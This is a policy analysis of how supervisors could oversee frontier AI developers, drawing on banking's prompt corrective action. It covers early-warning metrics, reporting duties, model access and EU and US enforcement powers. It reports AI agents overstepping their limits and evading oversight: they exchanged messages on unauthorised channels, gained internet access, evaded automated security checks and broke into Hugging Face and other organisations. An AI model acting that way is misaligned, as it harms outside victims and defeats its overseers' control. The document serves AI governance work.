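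A capital ratio divides a bank's loss-absorbing funds, such as shareholders' money, by its assets. Most ratios give risky assets more weight than safe ones. A bank with $9 billion of total capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 9 per cent. If it loses $2 billion, the ratio falls to about 7 per cent and the bank becomes undercapitalised. "Tier 1" capital is the kind that absorbs losses most reliably, and common equity is its strongest part. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with total assets without weighting them for risk. The OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a rule issued by the agency that supervises national banks, sets the following levels.

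| Level | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | No recovery plan needed |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Recovery plan and limits on growth |
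| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | Closure or takeover, normally within 90 days |

A bank drops a level if it misses any one of the ratios. The lowest level uses a different measure, tangible equity, which is mostly tier 1 capital. An undercapitalised bank normally has 45 days to file its plan, and the OCC has 60 days to answer. Officials keep some discretion throughout. After a hearing, they can treat a bank as one level lower because of unsafe practices or an uncorrected poor rating, but they cannot use this power to place it in the critical group. FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022), the deposit insurer's handbook, also covers extensions and an exception to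 the closure deadline.

Congress required each agency to set most of the capital levels by regulation, according to the FDIC's copy of the law. In 2013 the agencies used this authority to add the common equity ratio and raise the tier 1 requirement for a well-capitalised bank from 6 to 8 per cent, without a new statute.

For years the system seemed to work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2007 that regulators had generally applied it properly. The number of banks and thrifts below the adequate level had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, partly because the economy was strong. The system faced its first serious test in the financial crisis.

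GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reported that more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at a cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Every failed bank that had gone through prompt corrective action for lack of capital caused a loss to the fund, and as a share of assets those losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not. This was mainly because capital is a late sign of trouble. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before they reduce a bank's capital, and by the time its capital ratio falls, the bank may be too weak to save.

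Regulators often knew about the problems earlier. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or the capital rule applied. GAO found that measures of loan quality and liquidity helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. SVB's failure later exposed the same weakness.

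These results do not prove the rule was useless. A study of failed banks leaves out those that raised capital early to avoid the penalties, and regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to do so. *Fixing prompt corrective action* points out that the average loss rate was higher than before the rule existed, but that comparison also reflects the severity of the crisis. GAO later found that credit unions that survived were more likely to have faced corrective action early. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because credit unions with milder problems might have survived anyway.

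Before Congress passed the 1991 law, GAO's *Bank Supervision* examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of them. It called capital a lagging indicator and recommended a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress did tell regulators to set standards for management, loan quality and earnings, which show trouble earlier than capital does. But by 2011 the law only allowed regulators to act when a bank missed these standards, although it required them to act when capital fell too low.

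### A macro-prudential scheme for AI

Mehta draws on later banking reforms to design an early-warning system for models that developers use internally. Under "macro-prudential" regulation, supervisors look for risks that build up across an industry, such as several banks holding the same bad assets. An AI equivalent might be a method of defeating safeguards that works on several companies' models.

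Under the proposal, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a public coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists in an area such as cybersecurity or loss of control, who would have agreed in advance how to respond. For the United States, Mehta suggests two Commerce Department bodies as hosts, one of them CAISI. Neither can compel companies to report, so the scheme would start as a voluntary trial.

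Three scores would determine how strict the controls on each model are. "Effective Compute-at-Risk" estimates how far the damage from a misbehaving model could spread. It multiplies training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. "Cumulative Red-Team Hours" counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, and gives more weight to independent testers with deep access. The "Alignment Robustness Score" measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

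Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.15, its first score is 3.15 × 10^25, below the illustrative boundary of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but these count as 588 after weighting, and the tier requires 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to production software, freeze its number of users and tools, and commission an independent evaluation.

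The best feature of this design is that a developer that withholds information receives a worse score, which gives it a reason to answer questions even before anyone can compel it to. Mehta also proposes an index of how fast capabilities are growing across the industry. When the index rises, officials would have to decide whether to tighten controls and publicly explain their decision. They would keep their discretion, but they could no longer postpone a decision without explanation, as SVB's examiners did.

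The first score has a serious weakness because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems at the time. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous in a year, their autonomy factors would stay the same, and the score would not reflect the industry-wide change that the scheme is meant to detect. Mehta supplements the growth index with capability tests and benchmark trends, which would partly compensate for this, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

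Companies would also try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, much as banks choose favourable assumptions when they estimate how risky their own assets are. International banking rules now limit the benefit by requiring a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure under a standard method. Mehta recommends standard tables for scoring AI models and outside audits of the results. He admits that the scores may still be "estimates layered on estimates" and could falsely reassure people, so he wants to test them in exercises first.

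### Measures that would signal trouble sooner

The AI equivalents of bank capital are revenue and the number of serious incidents. Both are fairly easy to count, but a firm may build a dangerous model long before it earns much revenue, and serious incidents can be counted only after the harm has happened.

Planned training compute is the earliest indicator available, but it is only loosely related to danger. Capability tests during training come somewhat later and measure the risk more directly. A supervisor could also track how many agents a company runs internally, what they may do without approval, and what share of their actions anyone checks. A rapid increase in permissions without a matching increase in monitoring would be a warning even if nothing had gone wrong.

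Near misses, in which an agent tries to exceed its permissions and a safeguard stops it, may be the most useful measure. They are probably far more common than successful breaches. A rising rate could mean that agents are becoming harder to control or that the company has become better at detecting them, so the supervisor would need to know how much activity the company had monitored. Overdue repairs are easier to interpret. SVB had a long list of them when it failed, and an AI developer with a growing number of known but unfixed security problems would deserve close attention.

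There have been too few AI incidents for anyone to test these measures as GAO tested its bank indicators. Supervisors can build a comparable record only if they start collecting the same figures from every developer before they know which figures matter.

Early signals also produce more false alarms. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 quarterly company reports precede a serious failure. A measure that detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would raise 116 alarms, of which only 18 would be genuine. It would be hard to defend halting a company's work on each alarm, but reasonable to require officials to inspect the company within a week. The mandatory response to an early signal should therefore be quick and mild, and restrictions should follow if the inspection confirms the problem or the company fails to correct it.

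## Seeing inside the firm: reports, inspections and access to models

An information power is a legal right to demand documents, interviews, incident reports or access to a model. Supervisors need these powers because near misses, overdue repairs and other early signs of danger are visible mainly inside the company. The powers are stronger the more they let officials, rather than the developer, decide what the government sees.

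### Frameworks, incident reports and summaries

Of the ways to see inside a firm, a published safety framework gives a supervisor the least information. Officials learn which dangers a developer tests for and what it promises to do if a model proves dangerous. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It is also cheap, and it gives officials commitments they can hold the company to. But a framework describes what a company intends to do, so officials need another source to find out whether the company did it. California's SB 53 also lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or the public, provided it explains what kind of material it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

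Incident reports tell officials about actual events. The deadlines for the first report vary widely.

| Instrument | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident, or has good reason to believe it happened |
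| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | None in force, because Congress has not passed it | – |

The EU deadlines bind only companies that have signed the Code, and Meta has not. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. X signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, as Soares notes, but that chapter contains the deadlines, so X accepted them.

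As the Medicare breach showed, no deadline helps while the company itself does not know that anything has happened.

The company is also the first to judge whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. California law recognises four kinds. Two of them, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, count only if they cause death or injury. The third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the fourth kind seems able to cover it, and a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that it does not.

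European officials have already faced this uncertainty. In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company did report the Hugging Face breach, which led Euractiv to suggest that it interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly.

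News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had. He would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

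Under California's SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risk every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office about it. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so they can be franker than anything a company publishes. But developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the office no general right to demand the assessments behind them. Companies that sign the EU Code give the AI Office a fuller report on each systemic-risk model, including the results of its risk assessment, normally by the time the model is released.

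### Requests for documents and answers

A supervisor with the power to request documents can follow up on a vague summary. Under EU rules, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the records that the AI Act requires model providers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Each request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

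A company can still withhold anything officials do not know to ask for. Its authorised representatives or lawyers supply the answers, so the Commission is likely to receive a carefully edited account. Officials who suspect an answer is incomplete may struggle to prove it.

The Commission first used the power in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had confirmed the requests by 26 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

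One set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company must answer only if the request is made by formal decision. It may decline a simple request, though it risks a fine if it replies with false information. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for certain AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, does not contain this distinction, and under it the provider "shall supply the information requested". Mondaq therefore calls the requests legally binding, and the text supports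 that reading. In October, however, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not publicly known.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin cautions that her outlet had not verified the Euronews account. The requests may belong to the August round, since they cover the same subjects. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies on 11 October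 and that the requests did not mean it had found any violation.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and expert alerts

An interview can reveal what no document records, such as why an engineer on duty let a test continue. The Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But neither Article 91 nor Article 92, which covers access to models, mentions interviews. A company could dispute whether its employees have to answer, or send a lawyer with them. Bank examiners have an easier time because they talk to staff routinely, without first opening an investigation.

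Employees can also contact the regulator directly. The AI Office runs a confidential whistleblower tool, and Mätzler mentions a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on another provider's model. A tip can point officials to a document they would not have thought to request, but an employee first has to notice the problem, understand it and risk a career to report it. SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers one may have to rely on more general laws.

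The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. Most of the experts are academics, according to the European Commission. They have no right of their own to enter a company's laboratory, so they must rely on published evidence, their own tests of available models and whatever the Commission obtains for them.

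The panel also started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the full investigative powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel was missing for ten of those twelve months. On 9 October it held a special meeting on recent losses of control, ways of monitoring models, and AI systems that help to improve themselves.

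### Access to the model itself

Officials who can test a model do not have to trust the developer's own results. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the AI Office may test a model when documents are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, or when it wants to investigate an EU-wide systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

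A detailed regulation, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did. Access can include a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the company's employees have, or more, and the company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder their work. As written, these powers are strong. Evaluators who could use only the public version of a model would mostly be testing its safeguards and might never see what the model can do without them.

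The Commission can also make a company turn off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires this. A developer that could read those logs might train its next model to pass the same tests. But companies use logs to detect intruders, so switching them off while outsiders have access to the weights creates a security risk.

The new powers matter because the EU previously depended on the companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but the talks had not reached the question of access. Regnier avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for it. By then Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic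 later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access, and that Virkkunen gave an assurance that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The US and British testing bodies still rely on agreements. CAISI, under an earlier name, signed its first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks and safeguards. Other developers have since agreed to similar tests.

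Testers have found faults through these arrangements. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), OpenAI describes two previously unknown weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, they could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. In *Strengthening Our Safeguards Through Collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports that it gave government testers early versions of its safeguards and details of how they worked. The testers found a way around the safeguards, which led Anthropic to restructure them.

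Such tests can be quick and technically demanding because the developer and the testers cooperate. A company that expected a fine for each fault found might share less. But most public information about the findings comes from the companies, and readers cannot tell how many other faults the testers found or whether the developer fixed them. The developer also influences which model the testers see and how long they have to test it before release.

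A company whose only obligation is a voluntary agreement can decline testing without breaking the law. It may face bad publicity or lose goodwill in government, but the testers cannot demand access to its model. A developer can also choose which governments to work with, as Anthropic did when it let British officials test Mythos while talks with Brussels continued. Voluntary testing therefore works best with the companies most willing to cooperate.

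### Evaluators who stay inside the company

A supervisor with staff stationed at a company can see how it behaves between formal tests. An examiner who attends safety meetings and reads internal alerts can learn which warnings staff ignore or managers overrule. The company can still hold sensitive conversations elsewhere, and a resident examiner may come to share the views of its staff. No AI law now in force requires this arrangement.

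On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed a private form of inspection in which third-party evaluators would work inside the leading AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step on its own and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged his company would match it. Public evidence does not yet show that either company has carried out its promise.

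Even if they do, the evaluators will differ from supervisors because the company would grant them access by contract and could limit what they see and publish. Unless the contract said otherwise, they would have no duty to tell a government what they found. A legislature could remedy this by giving embedded evaluators a legal right to report dangers to officials, and by requiring a company that dismisses an evaluator to explain why in public.

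### Models that stay inside the company

Every power to gather information is hardest to use on models that a developer deploys only internally. Outsiders can examine a released model because customers use it and independent researchers test it, but a supervisor may not know that an internal model exists.

California comes closest to covering such models directly, because its duties begin with training instead of release. A developer's incident report must state whether the event involved internal use, and large developers' frameworks must address the risks of such use. New York will have similar rules from January 2027. But between quarterly summaries, a developer could give a model far wider permissions without anyone in government knowing.

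In the EU, the difficulty is defining when a model is on the market. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and protect their systems from intruders. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, but an internal research model was mainly responsible for the breach.

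The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside a laboratory, a definition that fits an accidental escape poorly. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents. A Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Virkkunen has also argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

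The Commission's position makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent does its victims the same harm whether or not its developer had offered it for sale. The position is less secure as a reading of the Act, and a court may eventually have to decide. In a Lawfare article from October 2026, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The argument for reporting would be weakest if an incident involved only unreleased prototypes. Even then, the Commission could ask how the developer protects the models it does sell, because the same weaknesses in its computer systems might endanger both.

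After the breach, U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A clear rule would require a developer to notify the supervisor before giving an internal model significant new permissions, and to report every serious attempt by a model to leave its test environment, successful or not. The second duty could produce many reports, so a supervisor might let developers report routine cases as a monthly total and require immediate notice only when a model escapes.

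### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and when

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the warnings began two months before the breach. From May, agents in training runs left messages for one another on an internal system not meant for this, and by 26 May some had gained unauthorised internet access. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking a cybersecurity test. Staff investigated and linked the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

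A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity made the internal system unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests two days later. From 8 July agents again reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material to help them with the test.

| Who learned what | Date | Time since the breach began | What could have shortened the delay |
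|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and the public, that an attack had happened | By 16 July | Up to 5 days | Live monitoring inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, that its systems showed suspicious activity | 19 July | 8 days | A duty to monitor agents, or an official's question on 16 July |
| Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 20 July | 9 days | Earlier detection by OpenAI |
| European Commission, that OpenAI was involved | Probably 20 or 21 July | 9 or 10 days | Earlier detection by OpenAI |
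| The public, that OpenAI was involved | 21 July | 10 days | Earlier detection by OpenAI |
| The public, how the breach happened | 26 August | 46 days | An official investigation with a deadline for publication |

The Commission's date is inferred. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials later said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew. Any government that OpenAI did not brief privately could have learned of its role from the 21 July announcement.

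Incident deadlines would have made little difference here, because OpenAI told the victim, the Commission and the public within about two days of first suspecting a problem, which would have met even New York's 72-hour limit. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company did not know what its agents were doing.

A supervisor with the power to demand information could have saved some of that time. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it said that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI übernimmt Verantwortung für KI-Hackerangriff*. Very few companies had agents capable of this, so the supervisor could have asked each of them that day to check its logs, three days before OpenAI noticed anything. The Commission, however, could not compel an answer until 2 August.

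After the breach, Anthropic carried out a similar check of more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. A power to order such checks across the industry would be useful, because one company's accident often points to a weakness that its competitors share.

Preventing the breach would have required someone to act on the earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how many the company missed. A duty to report near misses could have alerted a supervisor on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and a resident evaluator might have seen the agents' messages in May. Either might still have missed the danger, since OpenAI's own incident managers did not understand the messages. But an outsider would have had reason to ask why the tests were still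 running, and no deadline to finish them.

For the investigation afterwards, OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid human attention, which suggests more human monitoring might have helped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

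Publishing everything about an incident could expose security weaknesses, so a confidential investigation with a public summary would be safer. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the think tank cep, points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, and an aircraft maker cannot refuse them access on the grounds that the aircraft was a prototype.

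## Powers to stop, change or penalise what a firm does

An intervention power is a legal right to order, delay, restrict or forbid a firm's actions, or to penalise the firm. Without one, an official who learns of a danger inside a company can only ask it to act. If OpenAI had shared its alert of 27 June 2026 with a supervisor, no frontier AI law then in force in Europe or the United States would have let the supervisor halt the tests.

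### The enforcement ladder

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out a ladder of enforcement that regulators in many industries now use. Officials begin with advice and persuasion. If a company does not respond, they send a formal warning, then seek a civil penalty, then criminal charges, and finally suspend or revoke its licence, which closes the business. They return to milder measures when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the ladder as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

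A regulator's advice works only if the company believes that something worse could follow. Suppose a safety problem would cost $50 million to fix, and an order to stop selling the model would cost the company $2 billion. The company can expect to save money by fixing the problem if it thinks the chance of that order is above 2.5 per cent if it doesn't. If it is sure that the regulator will at most fine it $1 million, it saves $49 million by ignoring the advice.

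*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and adds a warning from banking. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse. It expressed concern for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A power can also be too severe to be a credible threat. No official would close a company with hundreds of millions of customers over a late incident report, and the company knows this. Regulators therefore need intermediate measures that are severe enough to influence companies but that officials would be willing to use.

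### The European Union's powers

Among Western laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to a full set of escalating enforcement steps. The first is technical talks between the AI Office and developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". If the talks are not enough, officials may use formal powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as three graduated steps: demanding information, evaluating the model and requesting measures.

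According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its *Article 101* page adds that a company that fails to comply can be fined, so in practice such a request works much like an order.

Read literally, the article makes it easier for the Commission to remove a model from the market than to have its developer make it safer. The Commission can request that a company reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and testing takes time. Withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect similar evidence for both measures.

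Withdrawal and recall also concern a model's availability on the market. Article 93 does not mention halting a training run or a developer's internal use of a model. The Commission could argue that such a halt would reduce systemic risk, but the company would have grounds to object. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of a model once the developer has published its weights.

A company can avoid a formal request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make legally binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law and thinks it could bring real changes without years of litigation. If the AI Office accepts vague assurances from the first companies, he expects the others to conclude that it does not want a confrontation.

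In an emergency, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show an apparent breach of the Act and urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It therefore could not use this power against a developer that complied with the Act but still built a dangerous model.

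The emergency power may also be vulnerable in court. Parliament and the Council wrote Article 93 into the Act, but the Commission adopted the rules on interim measures itself, under clauses that let it set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A company whose product launch was blocked could argue that a sales ban is more than procedural and so falls outside those clauses.

An ordinary fine takes longer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and open its file to the company's outside lawyers. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X under that act within months of the first duties taking effect in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he believes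 platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers.

### State penalties

The penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws enforce their transparency and reporting duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

None of the three laws gives officials a general power to halt a model. A company that published an honest framework, followed it and reported its incidents on time would comply, even if its model turned out to be very dangerous. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

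### What a fine costs a growing company

Article 101 limits a fine to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access, but the article applies the 3 per cent limit to them too. For a company with steady sales, the 3 per cent limit equals about 11 days' revenue, whatever the company's size.

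The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue, so it is a smaller share of a growing company's current revenue. If revenue has multiplied by g since the previous year, the maximum is 3/g per cent of current revenue. A developer that grew from €7 billion to €70 billion would pay at most €210 million, which is 0.3 per cent of its current revenue, or about 26 hours of sales. If revenue doubled every seven months, it would grow about 3.3-fold in a year and the maximum would equal about three days' sales. The alternative maximum of €15 million is higher only for companies whose previous year's revenue was below €500 million.

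Fixed penalties shrink even faster relative to a growing company's revenue, because they don't rise with it. The table shows how long companies of three sizes take to earn the amount of each penalty. The first size is the states' threshold for a large developer, the second is OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2024, and the third is the unconfirmed figure for September 2026.

| Maximum penalty | At $500 million a year | At $6 billion a year | At $70 billion a year |
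|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, for each day unregistered under the FRONTIER Act | 11 minutes | 53 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| $1 million, for one violation in California | 17.5 hours | 88 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| $10 million, for each day of defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | 7.3 days | 15 hours | 75 minutes |
| 3% of annual turnover in the EU, for a company with steady sales | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |

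Most of the federal bill's reporting duties carry a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion could break one such duty for a whole year and owe at most about half of one per cent of that revenue. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate, whereas the Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

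A company deciding whether to break a rule would compare the fine with what it could gain. A company with sales of $70 billion a year makes about $5.8 billion in sales a month. If releasing a model before completing its safety tests raised that month's sales by 5 per cent, it would gain about $290 million. If its revenue the year before had been $7 billion, that gain would exceed the largest fine the EU could impose, even if the company were certain to be caught.

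This comparison leaves out some of a penalty's effects. Many developers spend more than they earn, so a fine would strain them more than it would a profitable firm with the same revenue, and a public finding of wrongdoing may drive away business customers. Even so, the maximum fine should not lag behind a company's revenue merely because the company is growing quickly. A legislature could fix this by basing the maximum on four times the latest quarter's revenue.

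An order to withdraw a product keeps pace with a company's growth without any such adjustment, because the company loses its current sales. If the €70 billion developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a withdrawal would cost it about €38 million a day, and its losses would exceed the €210 million fine in under six days. A withdrawal would also disrupt every European business that had built on the model, so the company might expect officials to hesitate. The Commission would find it easier to threaten a partial restriction, such as a ban on new customers or on one risky feature.

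### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The power would cover training runs and internal agents, which Article 93 does not mention. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's law. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

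The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a fresh finding.

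Unless an order says otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a close copy. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These are the most severe powers in the bill, which provides few intermediate ones. The bill requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to check how they manage risk. The verifier recommends corrections, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary has no comparable power to order a correction when the verifier finds a serious weakness but no imminent catastrophe.

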